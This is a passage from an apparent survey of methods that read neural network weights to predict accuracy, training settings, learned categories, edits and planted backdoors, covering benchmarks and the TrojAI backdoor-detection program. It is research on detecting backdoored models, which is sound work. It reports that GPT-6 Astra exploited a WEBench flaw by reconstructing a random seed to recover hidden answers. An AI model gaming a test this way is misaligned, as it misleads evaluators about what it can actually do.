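To test the statistics-based predictors out of distribution, Unterthiner and colleagues applied each one, without adjusting it, to the zoos trained on the other datasets. The table gives Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.6 means the predictor ranks 80% of network pairs correctly.

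| Predictor trained on networks for | Tested on digits | Tested on clothing | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Tested on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Clothing | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| House numbers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The predictors rank networks trained on unfamiliar data well, but their accuracy estimates don't transfer as well. Most of the digit networks are more than 60% accurate, while no CIFAR-10 network reaches that level, so a predictor trained on one group tends to give estimates in the wrong range for the other. A user could pick the better of two networks with such a predictor but couldn't trust the predicted accuracy of either.

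The researchers also tested a predictor trained on small CIFAR-10 networks, using 14 statistics of the final layer, on a new architecture: 216 much larger ResNets, a type of image network with residual connections. For test accuracy, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 at the three widths in the collection. A τ of 0.28 means that the predictor put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions matched the ResNets' accuracy on their own training images somewhat better, with τ values of 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that the predictor had learned to estimate training accuracy rather than test accuracy. The small networks hardly overfit, so their training and test accuracy are almost equal, and testing the predictor on held-out networks from the same collection could not have revealed the difference.

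These experiments test the network axis, first with new datasets and then with a new architecture. The question is always about accuracy.

### Recovering training settings

Eilertsen and colleagues trained readers to predict how a network had been trained. Their zoo covers five image datasets, and its networks have between 20,000 and 390,000 weights. They discarded runs that had failed to learn, which removes the easiest signal in Unterthiner and colleagues' zoo. One reader was a deep network that processed the flattened weights as a sequence, and the other was a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, applied to statistics of each layer.

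On held-out networks of a single architecture, the deep reader identified the dataset, optimizer, nonlinear function, initialization method and use of data augmentation fairly accurately, but not the batch size. The researchers were surprised that a linear support vector machine was nearly as accurate, especially on the dataset, optimizer and nonlinear function. They could also see which statistics it used. It identified the dataset mostly from how sharply the weights vary within the first layer's filters, which affects how strongly those filters respond to edges in an image. For the optimizer, the most useful statistics were those of the biases in the convolutional layers.

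The deep reader clearly outperformed the simple classifier when each was given only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5% of a typical network. With this input, the simple classifier cannot identify which layer its statistics describe. The deep reader did well on most settings even though the zoo mixed several architectures, which suggests that the weights contain local patterns that averages and percentiles don't capture. But the training and test networks came from the same mix, so this was still a held-out test.

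How accurately a classifier can identify a network's training data also depends on the number of possible sources. *MLDS* (2021) applied standard classifiers, with default settings, to the weights of networks trained on data from different artificial sources. With five sources, a small neural network identified the right one for 99% to 100% of networks, and a decision tree did so for 88%. With 100 sources, and still 1,000 example networks for each, their accuracy fell to 46% and 3%, compared with 1% for guessing.

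### Learning to represent weights without labels

According to Han and colleagues, these first readers worked directly on the parameters, and designs that respect weight symmetries came later. Schürholt and colleagues moved toward such designs in 2021. They trained an encoder to compress a network's weights into a short vector, called a hyper-representation, which could help answer many questions rather than just one.

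Their method first turns the incoming weights of each neuron or filter into one token, so that a transformer can process the network as it would a sentence. The transformer's output is compressed into a vector z, and a second transformer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original weights from z. The training loss combines two terms:

loss = β × (reconstruction error) + (1 − β) × (contrastive loss)

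To compute the contrastive loss, the researchers make two altered copies of every network in a batch by reordering its neurons and sometimes setting a block of its weights to zero. The loss is low when the two copies of a network have similar vectors and the copies of different networks have dissimilar ones. The encoder learns from examples to ignore the order of neurons, whereas an equivariant architecture has this built in. On a zoo of networks with 100 weights each, the R² for rebuilding held-out networks was 0.49 with no alterations, 0.73 with reordering, and 0.84 with both reordering and zeroing.

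After training, the encoder is frozen, and each question needs only a linear predictor on z. On held-out networks from Unterthiner and colleagues' zoos, this method predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for a linear predictor on the layer statistics.

This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the learned representation, because a linear model misses much of the information in the statistics. On CIFAR-10 networks, Unterthiner and colleagues got an R² of 0.727 from the same statistics with a linear model and 0.984 with boosted trees. Schürholt and colleagues also included networks from earlier stages of training, so the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the advantage may come from presenting the information in a form that a linear model can use, rather than finding information that the statistics lack.

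The advantage mostly disappears on unseen zoos. Schürholt and colleagues trained an encoder and a predictor on one dataset's zoo to predict the gap between training and test accuracy, then applied both to another dataset's zoo. Within a zoo, τ was 0.35 to 0.56, but over the 12 transfers between zoos it averaged only 0.13 for the learned representation and 0.14 for the statistics. An average of 0.13 is not much better than guessing, although the researchers emphasize that their method wins most individual comparisons, and it beats the statistics in seven of the 12 transfers.

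The statistics transferred better than the learned representation for predicting how long a network had trained. With predictors trained on digit networks, both methods had a τ of about 0.46 on held-out digit networks. On the other three zoos, the statistics stayed between 0.41 and 0.46, while the learned representation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. For predicting accuracy itself, the learned representation's R² fell from 0.89 on digit networks to −1.37 on house-number networks and −1.53 on CIFAR-10 networks. The statistics did worse, at −1.80 and −3.37. Both methods had the problem with the range of their estimates that Unterthiner and colleagues had found.

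### One encoder for networks of different sizes

The 2021 encoder takes a whole network at once and accepts only one architecture. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) removed both limits with a method called SANE. It reshapes each layer into a matrix with one row per output channel, cuts the rows into tokens of a fixed length (288 numbers for the larger networks), and pads shorter rows with zeros. For example, a layer with 64 channels and 576 incoming weights per channel becomes 128 tokens. Each token also carries its position in the network, its layer, and its position within the layer.

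A ResNet-18, with about 12 million weights, becomes roughly 50,000 tokens. The encoder trains on short windows of a few hundred consecutive tokens, so its memory use doesn't grow with the size of the target network. Before tokenizing the weights, the method reorders each network's neurons to match a reference network as closely as possible, which halved the reconstruction error on held-out networks. SANE represents a whole network by averaging the vectors of all the network's tokens.

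The table gives the R² for predicting accuracy on held-out networks, with a linear predictor on top of each input.

| Zoo | Layer statistics | SANE |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, handwritten digits | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Small networks, house numbers | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Small networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.885 |
| Small networks, STL-10 (photographs) | 0.919 | 0.305 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | 0.802 | 0.795 |

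The learned encoder matches the statistics on three zoos and does worse on two, by a wide margin on STL-10. Averaging the tokens discards some information. When the predictor gets the full sequence of vectors instead, SANE's score on the digit networks rises to 0.987, the same score as with the statistics, but the predictor's input then grows with the size of the target network.

SANE can process architectures it never trained on, but there is less evidence that its output means the same thing for them. Schürholt and colleagues trained an encoder on ResNet-18 networks and applied it to public ResNets of other sizes and to VGG networks, an older design. They measured how widely each layer's token vectors spread out and averaged this over the layers. The average rose with the networks' accuracy, but they suggest this is because deeper networks have more layers with a high spread and are usually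 more accurate. The measure may therefore reflect depth more than quality. They did not train an accuracy predictor on one architecture and test it on another.

The researchers tested whether the decoder could produce useful starting weights for new datasets and architectures. An encoder and decoder trained on CIFAR-100 networks generated weights for Tiny-ImageNet, using five example networks already trained on that dataset. Before any further training, the generated networks were no better than guessing (0.6% accuracy). After one pass over the data they reached 39.4%, compared with 10.4% for networks that started from random weights. When the researchers also changed the architecture, the benefit shrank as the new networks got larger. These results suggest that the representation captures something reusable about weights, but the experiment didn't test how well a network can read other networks.

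The pooled graph reader of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues has since ranked unseen architectures by accuracy better than layer statistics did, but the gain was modest given how much more complicated the method is.

### Reading across training regimes

A zoo trained with random settings may miss some of the ways training can go wrong. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent et al., 2025) introduces 12 zoos built to cover them systematically. The networks vary in load, which is the amount or difficulty of the data relative to the size of the network, and in temperature, which is the noisiness of training. Earlier research had divided the combinations of load and temperature into five phases, including one where networks generalize well, one where they overfit, and others where they are too small or have not learned enough. The zoos contain about 2,500 networks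 with 11,000 to 900 million weights. Most classify images, but one zoo consists of GPT-2 language models and another of networks that solve a physics equation.

In a small experiment on the ResNet-18 zoos, the researchers applied a linear predictor to simple weight statistics. On held-out networks, R² for test accuracy was 0.89 to 0.92 on three datasets but only 0.54 on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.53 to 0.67 for the gap between training and test accuracy, and 0.48 to 0.79 for the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from their trained values.

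Results were much less consistent for properties that involve two networks, such as mode connectivity (whether a path of low error connects two separately trained networks). R² ranged from 0.81 on CIFAR-10 to −2.93 on CIFAR-100. This isn't surprising, since the weights of one network can't fully determine how it relates to another.

The experiment did not compare the statistics with a learned reader. The statistics remained informative in a zoo that mixes all five phases, but the predictor had seen every phase in training. An auditor would also want to know whether a reader trained only on well-trained networks could judge overfitted ones, and testing that would require leaving a whole phase out of training. The zoos contain three seeds for each combination of settings, so such a test should keep all three on the same side of the train-test split.

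### ProbeX: reading one layer of a large model

Weight statistics predict a network's accuracy well because successful training changes the overall size and spread of its weights. They are much worse at predicting what a network has learned. Horwitz and colleagues developed a reader called ProbeX to identify which categories of image were used to train networks with hundreds of millions of weights.

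ProbeX reads a single weight matrix X from one layer. The simplest alternative is a linear reader with a separate coefficient for every entry of X and every possible answer, which can require more than a billion coefficients. ProbeX instead multiplies X by a set of learned vectors u₁, u₂, and so on, called probes, and looks at the results:

output = T · Σₗ Mₗ relu(VᵀX uₗ)

Each product Xuₗ is the layer's response to one probe. The matrix V, which all probes share, shortens the response to 128 numbers. A small matrix Mₗ, specific to that probe, then processes the shortened response, and the reader adds up the results for all 128 probes. T turns the sum into an answer. Training adjusts the probes and these matrices together, and takes under ten minutes on a small graphics processor. Horwitz and colleagues prove that without the relu, and with enough probes, this kind of reader can express everything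 the linear reader can.

Probing a hidden layer, unlike probing a whole network, is sensitive to the order of the neurons. If the neurons that feed into X are reordered, the same probe produces a different response. ProbeX therefore depends on the basis shared by networks that descend from a common ancestor, a group that Horwitz and colleagues call a Model Tree. For a collection with several trees, they train one ProbeX reader per tree and assign each network to the tree whose average weights are closest to its own. This method assigned every network to the correct tree.

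The first test of ProbeX used 4,000 image classifiers from four trees, three of vision transformers and one of ResNets. Each classifier had been fine-tuned on a random 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and the reader had to predict for each class whether it was among the 50. On held-out classifiers, where guessing gives 50%, ProbeX was right 71% to 89% of the time and the linear reader 61% to 71%. Boosted decision trees using layer statistics scored 63% on the ResNets but only 50% to 52% on the transformers, although the same kind of statistics almost perfectly predict accuracy in Unterthiner and colleagues' zoo.

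### What "zero-shot" covers

Horwitz and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They trained each adapter on five to ten pictures from one category of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One collection has 5,000 adapters for 200 categories, mostly animal breeds. They computed the product BA for one layer of each adapter and trained ProbeX to map it to a vector close to CLIP's vector for the category's name. CLIP is a pair of networks that place images and text in a common space, so that a picture of a beagle and the word "beagle" get similar vectors.

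They excluded 30 categories from training. To classify an adapter trained on one of these, they computed the CLIP vectors of the 30 names and picked the name whose vector was closest to ProbeX's output. This was correct 89.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing. A linear reader scored 70.6%, and the best reader based on weight statistics scored 14.7%. A harder version had 1,000 categories, with only five adapters for each and 150 categories excluded from training. On this version, ProbeX scored 50.5%, and the best reader based on weight statistics scored 4.5%.

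"Zero-shot" here means that the reader can give an answer that was never correct for any of its training examples. This is real progress toward answering unseen questions, and an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of outputs could not do it. But the question is always which category the adapter was trained on. The excluded categories come from the same source as the others, so a reader tested on one breed of dog may have trained on several similar breeds. The reader also chooses only among the excluded names, one of which is always right. In a more open task, the reader judges whether an adapter belongs to a given category by comparing it with known examples. ProbeX had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79 on this task, depending on how many examples it used.

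The test of generalization to unseen networks was easier, because the new adapters all modify closely related versions of Stable Diffusion, with the same inner dimension and similar training settings. Horwitz and colleagues state that ProbeX can't generalize to a new Model Tree and needs a new reader for each one. In preliminary experiments on their image classifiers, a reader aligned with text worked for familiar categories but not for excluded ones. They suspect that Stable Diffusion is easier because some of its layers take text as input, which may tie the weights of those layers to the meanings of words.

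The choice of reader mattered far more for excluded categories than for familiar ones. Removing the ReLU from ProbeX lowered its accuracy on excluded categories from 89.8% to 56.4%. On new adapters for familiar categories, accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.3%, so a held-out test limited to those categories would have shown little difference between the two designs.

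## Tests where the right answer is known by construction

Anyone can check a prediction of a network's accuracy by running the network on test images. A claim about how the network works is much harder to check, because usually nobody knows the right answer. If a reader reports that a language model adds numbers digit by digit and carries the ones, a researcher would have to reverse-engineer the model by hand to find out if that's true. *TracrBench* (2024) cites the shortage of fully understood models as one reason new interpretability methods are hard to develop.

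Researchers can get around the shortage by building networks for which they already know the answer. They can write the weights themselves, ask a question that a computer can answer exactly, or record what they did to a trained network.

### Compiling programs into weights

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. For example, one program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter x. It first marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the first step into a layer of neurons and the second into an attention head, and it gives each intermediate value its own place in the residual stream. Because the network is compiled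 from the program, the program is a correct description of how the network works.

Two early projects, Langosco and colleagues' *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* and Thurnherr and Riesen's *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained readers to reverse this process and recover the program from the weights. One can score a decompiler on exact recovery, where its output must match the original program, or on functional recovery, where the program it outputs only has to compute the same thing. Functional recovery is the fairer measure, since many programs are equivalent.

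A test on new compiled programs varies the algorithm but not the process that produced the weights. A compiler follows fixed conventions about where it stores variables, such as giving each one its own coordinates. A decompiler could learn those conventions and work on every program the compiler accepts, yet fail on a network trained by gradient descent to do the same job, because training doesn't necessarily keep variables separate in this way. *Tracr* lists expressivity, efficiency and realism as limitations, and acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

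Testing a method also takes many models, and RASP programs are hard to write. *TracrBench* had language models write them, but this was difficult even for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the best models it tried. By late 2026, language models could write the weights directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, to Claude Opus 5.5 and forbade any training. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on hidden examples, often by implementing a textbook algorithm. One network finds a greatest common divisor by repeatedly replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) until one of the two is 0. A fresh session of Opus could rebuild each network with the same accuracy from a description of at most 200 words. Each network therefore comes with a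 tested explanation in English, the kind of label a reader needs for training.

### Simulating a network from its weights

A computer can calculate exactly what any network outputs on a given input. Kabra and colleagues used this as a first test of whether a language model can use weights at all, before moving on to backdoors.

The reader is the 3-billion-parameter language model described earlier, which takes rows of weights as if they were tokens. Each target is a transformer with one layer, a residual stream of 8 numbers, two attention heads and 16 hidden neurons. It assigns each four-token sequence to one of ten classes. It has about 2,000 weights, not counting its 1,000 token vectors, which the reader doesn't receive. The reader gets a different target at every training step, so it can't succeed by memorizing one.

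Most of the computation inside such a target is multiplying a matrix W by a vector h, so the reader's training starts with this operation on random numbers. In one exercise, the reader must pick the largest of the ten entries of W·h. For about 2,000 steps it did no better than guessing, at 10%. Around step 2,200 its accuracy jumped to about 92%, a pattern that researchers call *grokking*. The jump did not occur when Kabra and colleagues removed the tags that mark which matrix a row belongs to, or when they cut the learning rate to a third.

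They then asked the reader to simulate the target's whole block of neurons in one pass:

output = h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h)

GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The reader's accuracy rose to 45% and stayed there. Because the block has a residual connection that adds its result to h, a classifier that looks only at h and ignores both weight matrices scores 45.1%. The reader had learned this shortcut instead of learning to process the matrices. With ten classes, 45% is more than four times the rate for guessing, so without the comparison it could easily have been mistaken for partial success at reading weights.

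Kabra and colleagues solved the problem by using ordinary code, instead of the language model, to chain the steps. To simulate one run of the target, the reader now makes five passes, each computing one matrix product. The code does everything between passes, including normalization, GELU, biases, residual connections and the multiplication by the attention output matrix. Each pass has to produce W·h alone, so copying h no longer helps. Training had four stages, from random matrices to real trained transformers, and the final accuracy on held-out transformers was 99.0%.

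Those transformers provide a held-out test, but it requires only a small generalization to new networks. The same generator makes the training and test targets, with the same architecture and the same kind of task, a random assignment of tokens to classes. Only the specific assignment and training settings such as the number of steps and the learning rate differ.

The reader's first scores on trained transformers are more informative. At the start of the last training stage, it had seen only random matrices, yet it scored 88% to 93% on trained transformers. Trained weights are a different kind of input, so this suggests that the reader had learned something close to multiplication, not just patterns in how the random matrices were generated. Multiplication works for any matrix, but this reader accepts only rows of 8 or 16 numbers, and a row in a large language model has thousands.

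The experiment shows that a language model can learn to use weights as numbers, which had been an open question. It provides little evidence about whether the model could describe a network, because the model always gets the same question, which a computer can answer exactly without it. The skill also seems narrow, since a backdoor detector that started from the trained simulator did worse overall than one trained from scratch.

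### General-purpose models without tools

Kabra and colleagues' reader needed hundreds of thousands of training examples to learn a single operation. In November 2026, several groups tested language models that had no special training for reading weights. These models were not trained on a set of target networks, so in principle every network and question is new to them.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) started this line of work with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text, with no tools, and asked which game the network played. Astra correctly identified Breakout with 99% confidence. Honnibal (2026) tabulates the experiments in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. Astra identified all four games and all three shapes that small image-generating networks produced. In the experiments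 on language models, it worked by writing Python, but still couldn't identify from the weights which of two 270-million-parameter models was sycophantic. It was right three times out of three when given their attention patterns.

These are small samples. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) objects that some of the results rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems that the researchers designed themselves. The game networks were also unusually easy to read. Their input is a grid with labelled channels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and the first layer has separate weights for every cell. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to plot how strongly the first layer responds to each cell. In the Breakout plot, the player appears as a horizontal line along the bottom, and Goedecke argues that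 a person could name most of the games from such pictures. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reports that a much smaller model could do one of the same tasks.

Ahmed removed the helpful labels and tested Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, trained on five datasets. Claude was good at local arithmetic. For example, a normalization layer keeps a running estimate of each channel's variance, which starts at 1 and by default retains 90% of its old value at each training step. One network's estimates were near 0.729, which is 0.9³, and Claude correctly inferred that it had trained for about three steps.

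Claude was much worse at working out what a network was for. It named CIFAR-10 as the dataset for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, and MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, for two networks trained on Japanese characters. It said that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had learned to recognize animals, and all six classes it listed were wrong.

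Another of Ahmed's controls distinguishes reading the weights from recalling the standard class order. In the standard CIFAR-10 order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed renumbered a trained network's outputs so that the vehicles became 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found that these four outputs belonged together, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it still named the classes in the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

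Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may not be feasible for any reader. Still, the failure looks a lot like the 45% plateau. When nothing outside the model chained the steps together, both readers used the information that was easy to extract and filled in the rest without tracing the computation.

### General-purpose models that can write code

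A model that can run Python can multiply matrices with code instead of working out the products itself. It can write the kind of code that Kabra and colleagues wrote for their reader, and adapt it to each network.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* introduces WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks that directly compares constructed and trained networks. Reading networks is one of ten kinds of task, and others include repairing and merging them. GPT-6 Astra could write programs and run a target network up to 50 times, but could not train or fit anything. It passed all 478 instances in which a program had written the weights. The other 983 instances nearly all involved trained weights, and it failed 243 of them.

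One generator builds a network that processes a sequence step by step and contains several counters, then shuffles and rescales its units to hide the design. In one task, Astra had to say how many steps each output of a network with six counters takes to start repeating. The answer can exceed 10¹³, but a single run shows only 1,024 steps. Astra found each counter's period in the weights and combined the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. It passed all 20 instances without running any of the networks.

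On trained networks, Astra failed only 6% of instances when the weights and any assumptions stated in the task determined the answer, but 31% when the answer depended on how the network behaves on real data that Astra didn't have. Trained weights alone therefore don't explain the failures. On reading tasks of the second type, Astra passed 65 of 126. One of these tasks asked it to name the shuffled outputs of a classifier for 12 pet breeds, and it passed 2 of 12 on the versions that gave it three names or none. It had matched breeds to outputs by the similarity of their weights, and swapping one pair of look-alike breeds was enough to fail. Many questions an auditor cares about are also of the second type, since they concern what a model will do with real inputs.

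These failure rates can change from one model to the next. Eight models attempted 30 instances from the tasks where Astra had done worst. Astra passed 43% of them and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 97%, including 14 of the 15 that involved unseen photographs.

Building the answers into a test can also leave traces that reveal them, as happened in WEBench. In early versions of some tasks, the networks' starting weights came from a random number generator with a short seed, and training had left some of those weights untouched. Astra tried to recover the generator's seed in 25 instances and succeeded in 15. In one instance it reconstructed the generator's full internal state, regenerated the starting weights and used them to obtain the hidden answers. After the benchmark's creators closed this route, Astra's passes on the output-naming task fell from four of five to zero of five. They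 caught the exploit because they could inspect Astra's programs, but a trained reader that picked up a similar trace would leave no such record.

A second benchmark, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), has ten reading tasks in which models may not run the target. The tasks include identifying the environment a small control network was trained in and working out from the change in a model's weights what concept fine-tuning taught it. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, and the other three models scored between 0.470 and 0.671. Each model made only one or two attempts per task.

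### Trained language models with a recorded history

The remaining option is to change an ordinary trained model in a known way and ask what changed. Moreira and Lumburovska (2026), in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, do this with public language models of 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tune the models on chosen data, merge them, transplant layers, or plant backdoors. They then shuffle the neurons and attention heads so that a reader can't identify a model by matching it to a public copy. A score of 0 means the reader does no better than guessing from the question alone, and 100 is perfect. The table gives results for two of the strongest readers.

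| Question | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers came from another model? | 100 | 100 |
| Which of two near-identical models has a backdoor? | 97 | 64 |
| What phrase triggers the backdoor? | 85 | 50 |
| Which of three kinds of edit was made, and in which layer? | 84 | 65 |
| In what proportions were two or three models merged? | 76 | 36 |
| Which two datasets was the model fine-tuned on, and in what shares? | 63 | 56 |
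| What was the edit? (open-ended) | 62 | 25 |
| Which of two near-identical models is sycophantic? | 49 | 67 |
| Did fine-tuning last 1, 3 or 10 passes over the data? | 32 | 10 |

Sol averaged 74 across all the reading tasks and Opus averaged 53, while seven of the eleven readers averaged below 18. Gradient descent produced nearly all the weights in these models, so the best results are evidence that reading can work outside constructed networks. But each row is based on three to ten attempts, and in some of them the reader could run the model or see its attention patterns.

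Several of the questions are also easier than an audit would be. A reader that has to pick the backdoored model out of a pair can undo the shuffling and compare the two sets of weights, but an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the suspect model to compare against. Moreira and Lumburovska can only ask about changes they made. They know what they added to a public model but not everything it had already learned, so their answer key can't cover behaviour that nobody planted.

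## Backdoor detection on withheld networks and unseen attacks

Outsiders have tested weight readers on backdoors for longer than on any other question. In most of the work described so far, the same people built the reader, trained the target networks and ran the test. Backdoors make these jobs easy to separate, because whoever plants one knows the right answer and can hand the network to someone else. That person is unlikely to find the backdoor by ordinary testing, since the network behaves normally until the trigger appears. Since 2020, a US government program has run competitions in which one group plants backdoors and others try to detect them.

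Since a backdoor detector answers only one question, these tests show how readers cope with new networks, not new questions.

### The TrojAI program

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI program in 2019 and started it in 2020 ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competition rounds, each on one kind of network. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and eventually large language models.

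For each round, evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner institutions trained a collection of networks, planted backdoors in about half of them, and usually divided the collection into three sets. They published the training set with its labels for research teams to build detectors. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software. NIST ran the detectors without internet access on a secret test set and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It then ran the best detectors on a third set, the holdout set, to check whether teams had tuned them to the test scores by submitting repeatedly.

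The first round had 1,000 training networks, 100 test networks and 100 holdout networks. Across the program, the evaluators built 19,264 networks, from tiny networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They kept the test networks secret partly because the program's goal was to develop automatic detectors, and a team with access could have solved cases by inspecting the networks manually.

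The evaluators had full control over the networks but still found it hard to keep the labels "clean" and "backdoored" meaningful. A badly trained classifier that always mistakes one class for another looks much like a backdoored one, and such networks caused false alarms throughout the program. The evaluators therefore trained the networks to high accuracy and made them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an ordinary network. The clean networks an auditor examines would be less carefully trained, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms on them than it did in TrojAI.

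### What weight analysis could detect

Most detectors took one of two approaches. *Weight analysis* trains a classifier on features of the weights, so it is a weight reader. *Trigger inversion* uses the network's behaviour to search for an input that sets off a backdoor, which requires running the network many times. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew. Weight analysis was much faster, but it did best on small networks when reference sets were available and was much less effective on large ones.

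A team at the International Computer Science Institute used a simple form of weight analysis. They computed statistics for each layer or channel, such as the mean, the norm and the largest singular values, then trained an ensemble of decision trees on them. Their AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 across seven rounds. Results varied even between similar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.99 in two of the three malware rounds and 0.72 in the third.

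When the dataset and trigger type stayed the same, detection got worse as the networks got larger. One explanation is that a large network has capacity beyond what its main task needs, so a backdoor can consist of many small changes that each look normal. Another is that a larger network yields more features, so the detector needs more training networks to avoid overfitting. Reese and colleagues acknowledge the second explanation and warn that differences between architectures make the trend even harder to interpret.

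The language-model rounds can't show which explanation is right, because each provided only 11 or 12 training models. Poor performance by a weight reader trained on so few examples would be weak evidence that backdoors in large models leave no readable traces.

Respecting weight symmetries didn't give a decisive advantage. A team at SRI International built readers that ignore the order of both neurons and layers, hoping this would help with unseen architectures. In the first malware round, such a reader had an AUROC of 0.80 with raw weights as input and 0.67 with histograms of them, while the simple statistics reached 0.99. The team suspects that ignoring layer order was too strong an assumption. The raw-weight version also needed too much memory for most rounds.

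### Running detectors on other rounds

The evaluators tested directly whether detectors had become too specialized. They ran submissions from each of three image-classification rounds (2, 3 and 4) on the networks from the other two. The test included every type of detector the teams submitted, not only those that analyze weights.

Most detectors did much worse on rounds other than the one they were built for. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 detectors did well on round 4 but not on the earlier rounds. The best results came from a team whose round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the program.

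That success seems weaker than it looks, because the team had already worked with the training networks from rounds 2 and 3 when it built its round 4 detectors. Running an old detector on a later round better tests whether it works on unseen networks. The team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3, and several did well on round 2, but none did well on round 4.

The evaluators also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of round 4. Detectors often did better on the training networks than on the others, which indicates some overfitting. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. Its next submission did worse on the training set and better on the others. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams had apparently not overfit to the test set through repeated submissions.

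Nobody could test the largest transfer, from images to text, because a detector built for one kind of network would not run on the other. When Reese and colleagues say that detection crosses domains poorly, they mean that rebuilding a method for each domain took the teams a lot of work, not that a trained reader failed when transferred.

### A linear classifier on raw weights

A linear reader of flattened weights was competitive in most of the TrojAI rounds where it was entered, although the symmetry arguments suggest it should do badly. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats each weight as a feature and looks for a linear boundary between clean and backdoored networks. The main method subtracts the weights of the pre-trained network that the targets started from, if there is one, and rescales each block of weights.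 It keeps the 25 blocks that best separate the training networks, then the 1,000 best individual weights, and fits a logistic regression to those, with a separate classifier for each architecture. The team used this method in every round, while their competitors generally tailored their methods to each round.

The table gives AUROC on the later rounds, with a dash where there is no result to compare.

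| Round | Task | Weight statistics (Reese and colleagues) | Linear classifier (Huster and colleagues) | Best competing entry in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game playing | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
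| 16 | Game playing | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Round 13 is the most relevant for unseen attacks because its training and test networks had different distributions and triggers. The linear classifier did little better than guessing in that round. According to Huster and colleagues, the only entry to exceed 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

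Their other experiments fit the argument that a common ancestor gives networks a shared basis. In a 2022 competition, every network had started from its own random weights, and the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.54 on digit classifiers and 0.44 on traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting the numbers within each block, which removes the effect of neuron order, raised these to 0.87 and 0.90. On the vision transformers of round 11, which did share an ancestor, sorting lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.81 because it removed useful information about position.

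Huster and colleagues also ran a small test on an unseen trigger. They trained 400 clothing classifiers from random weights, some clean and some backdoored with one of two visual triggers, then trained a detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. So a weight reader can sometimes detect a trigger it never trained on, at least when the dataset and architecture stay the same and both triggers are small image patterns.

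It is harder to say why any of this works. Huster and colleagues found that in round 11 the average weight sizes of backdoored and clean networks overlapped almost completely, though a backdoored network might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier given the size of the weights in every block was still right 64% of the time, so the sizes contain some information. But if nobody knows why a feature works, it is hard to predict which new attack will make it stop working.

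### Perfect scores on LoRA adapters

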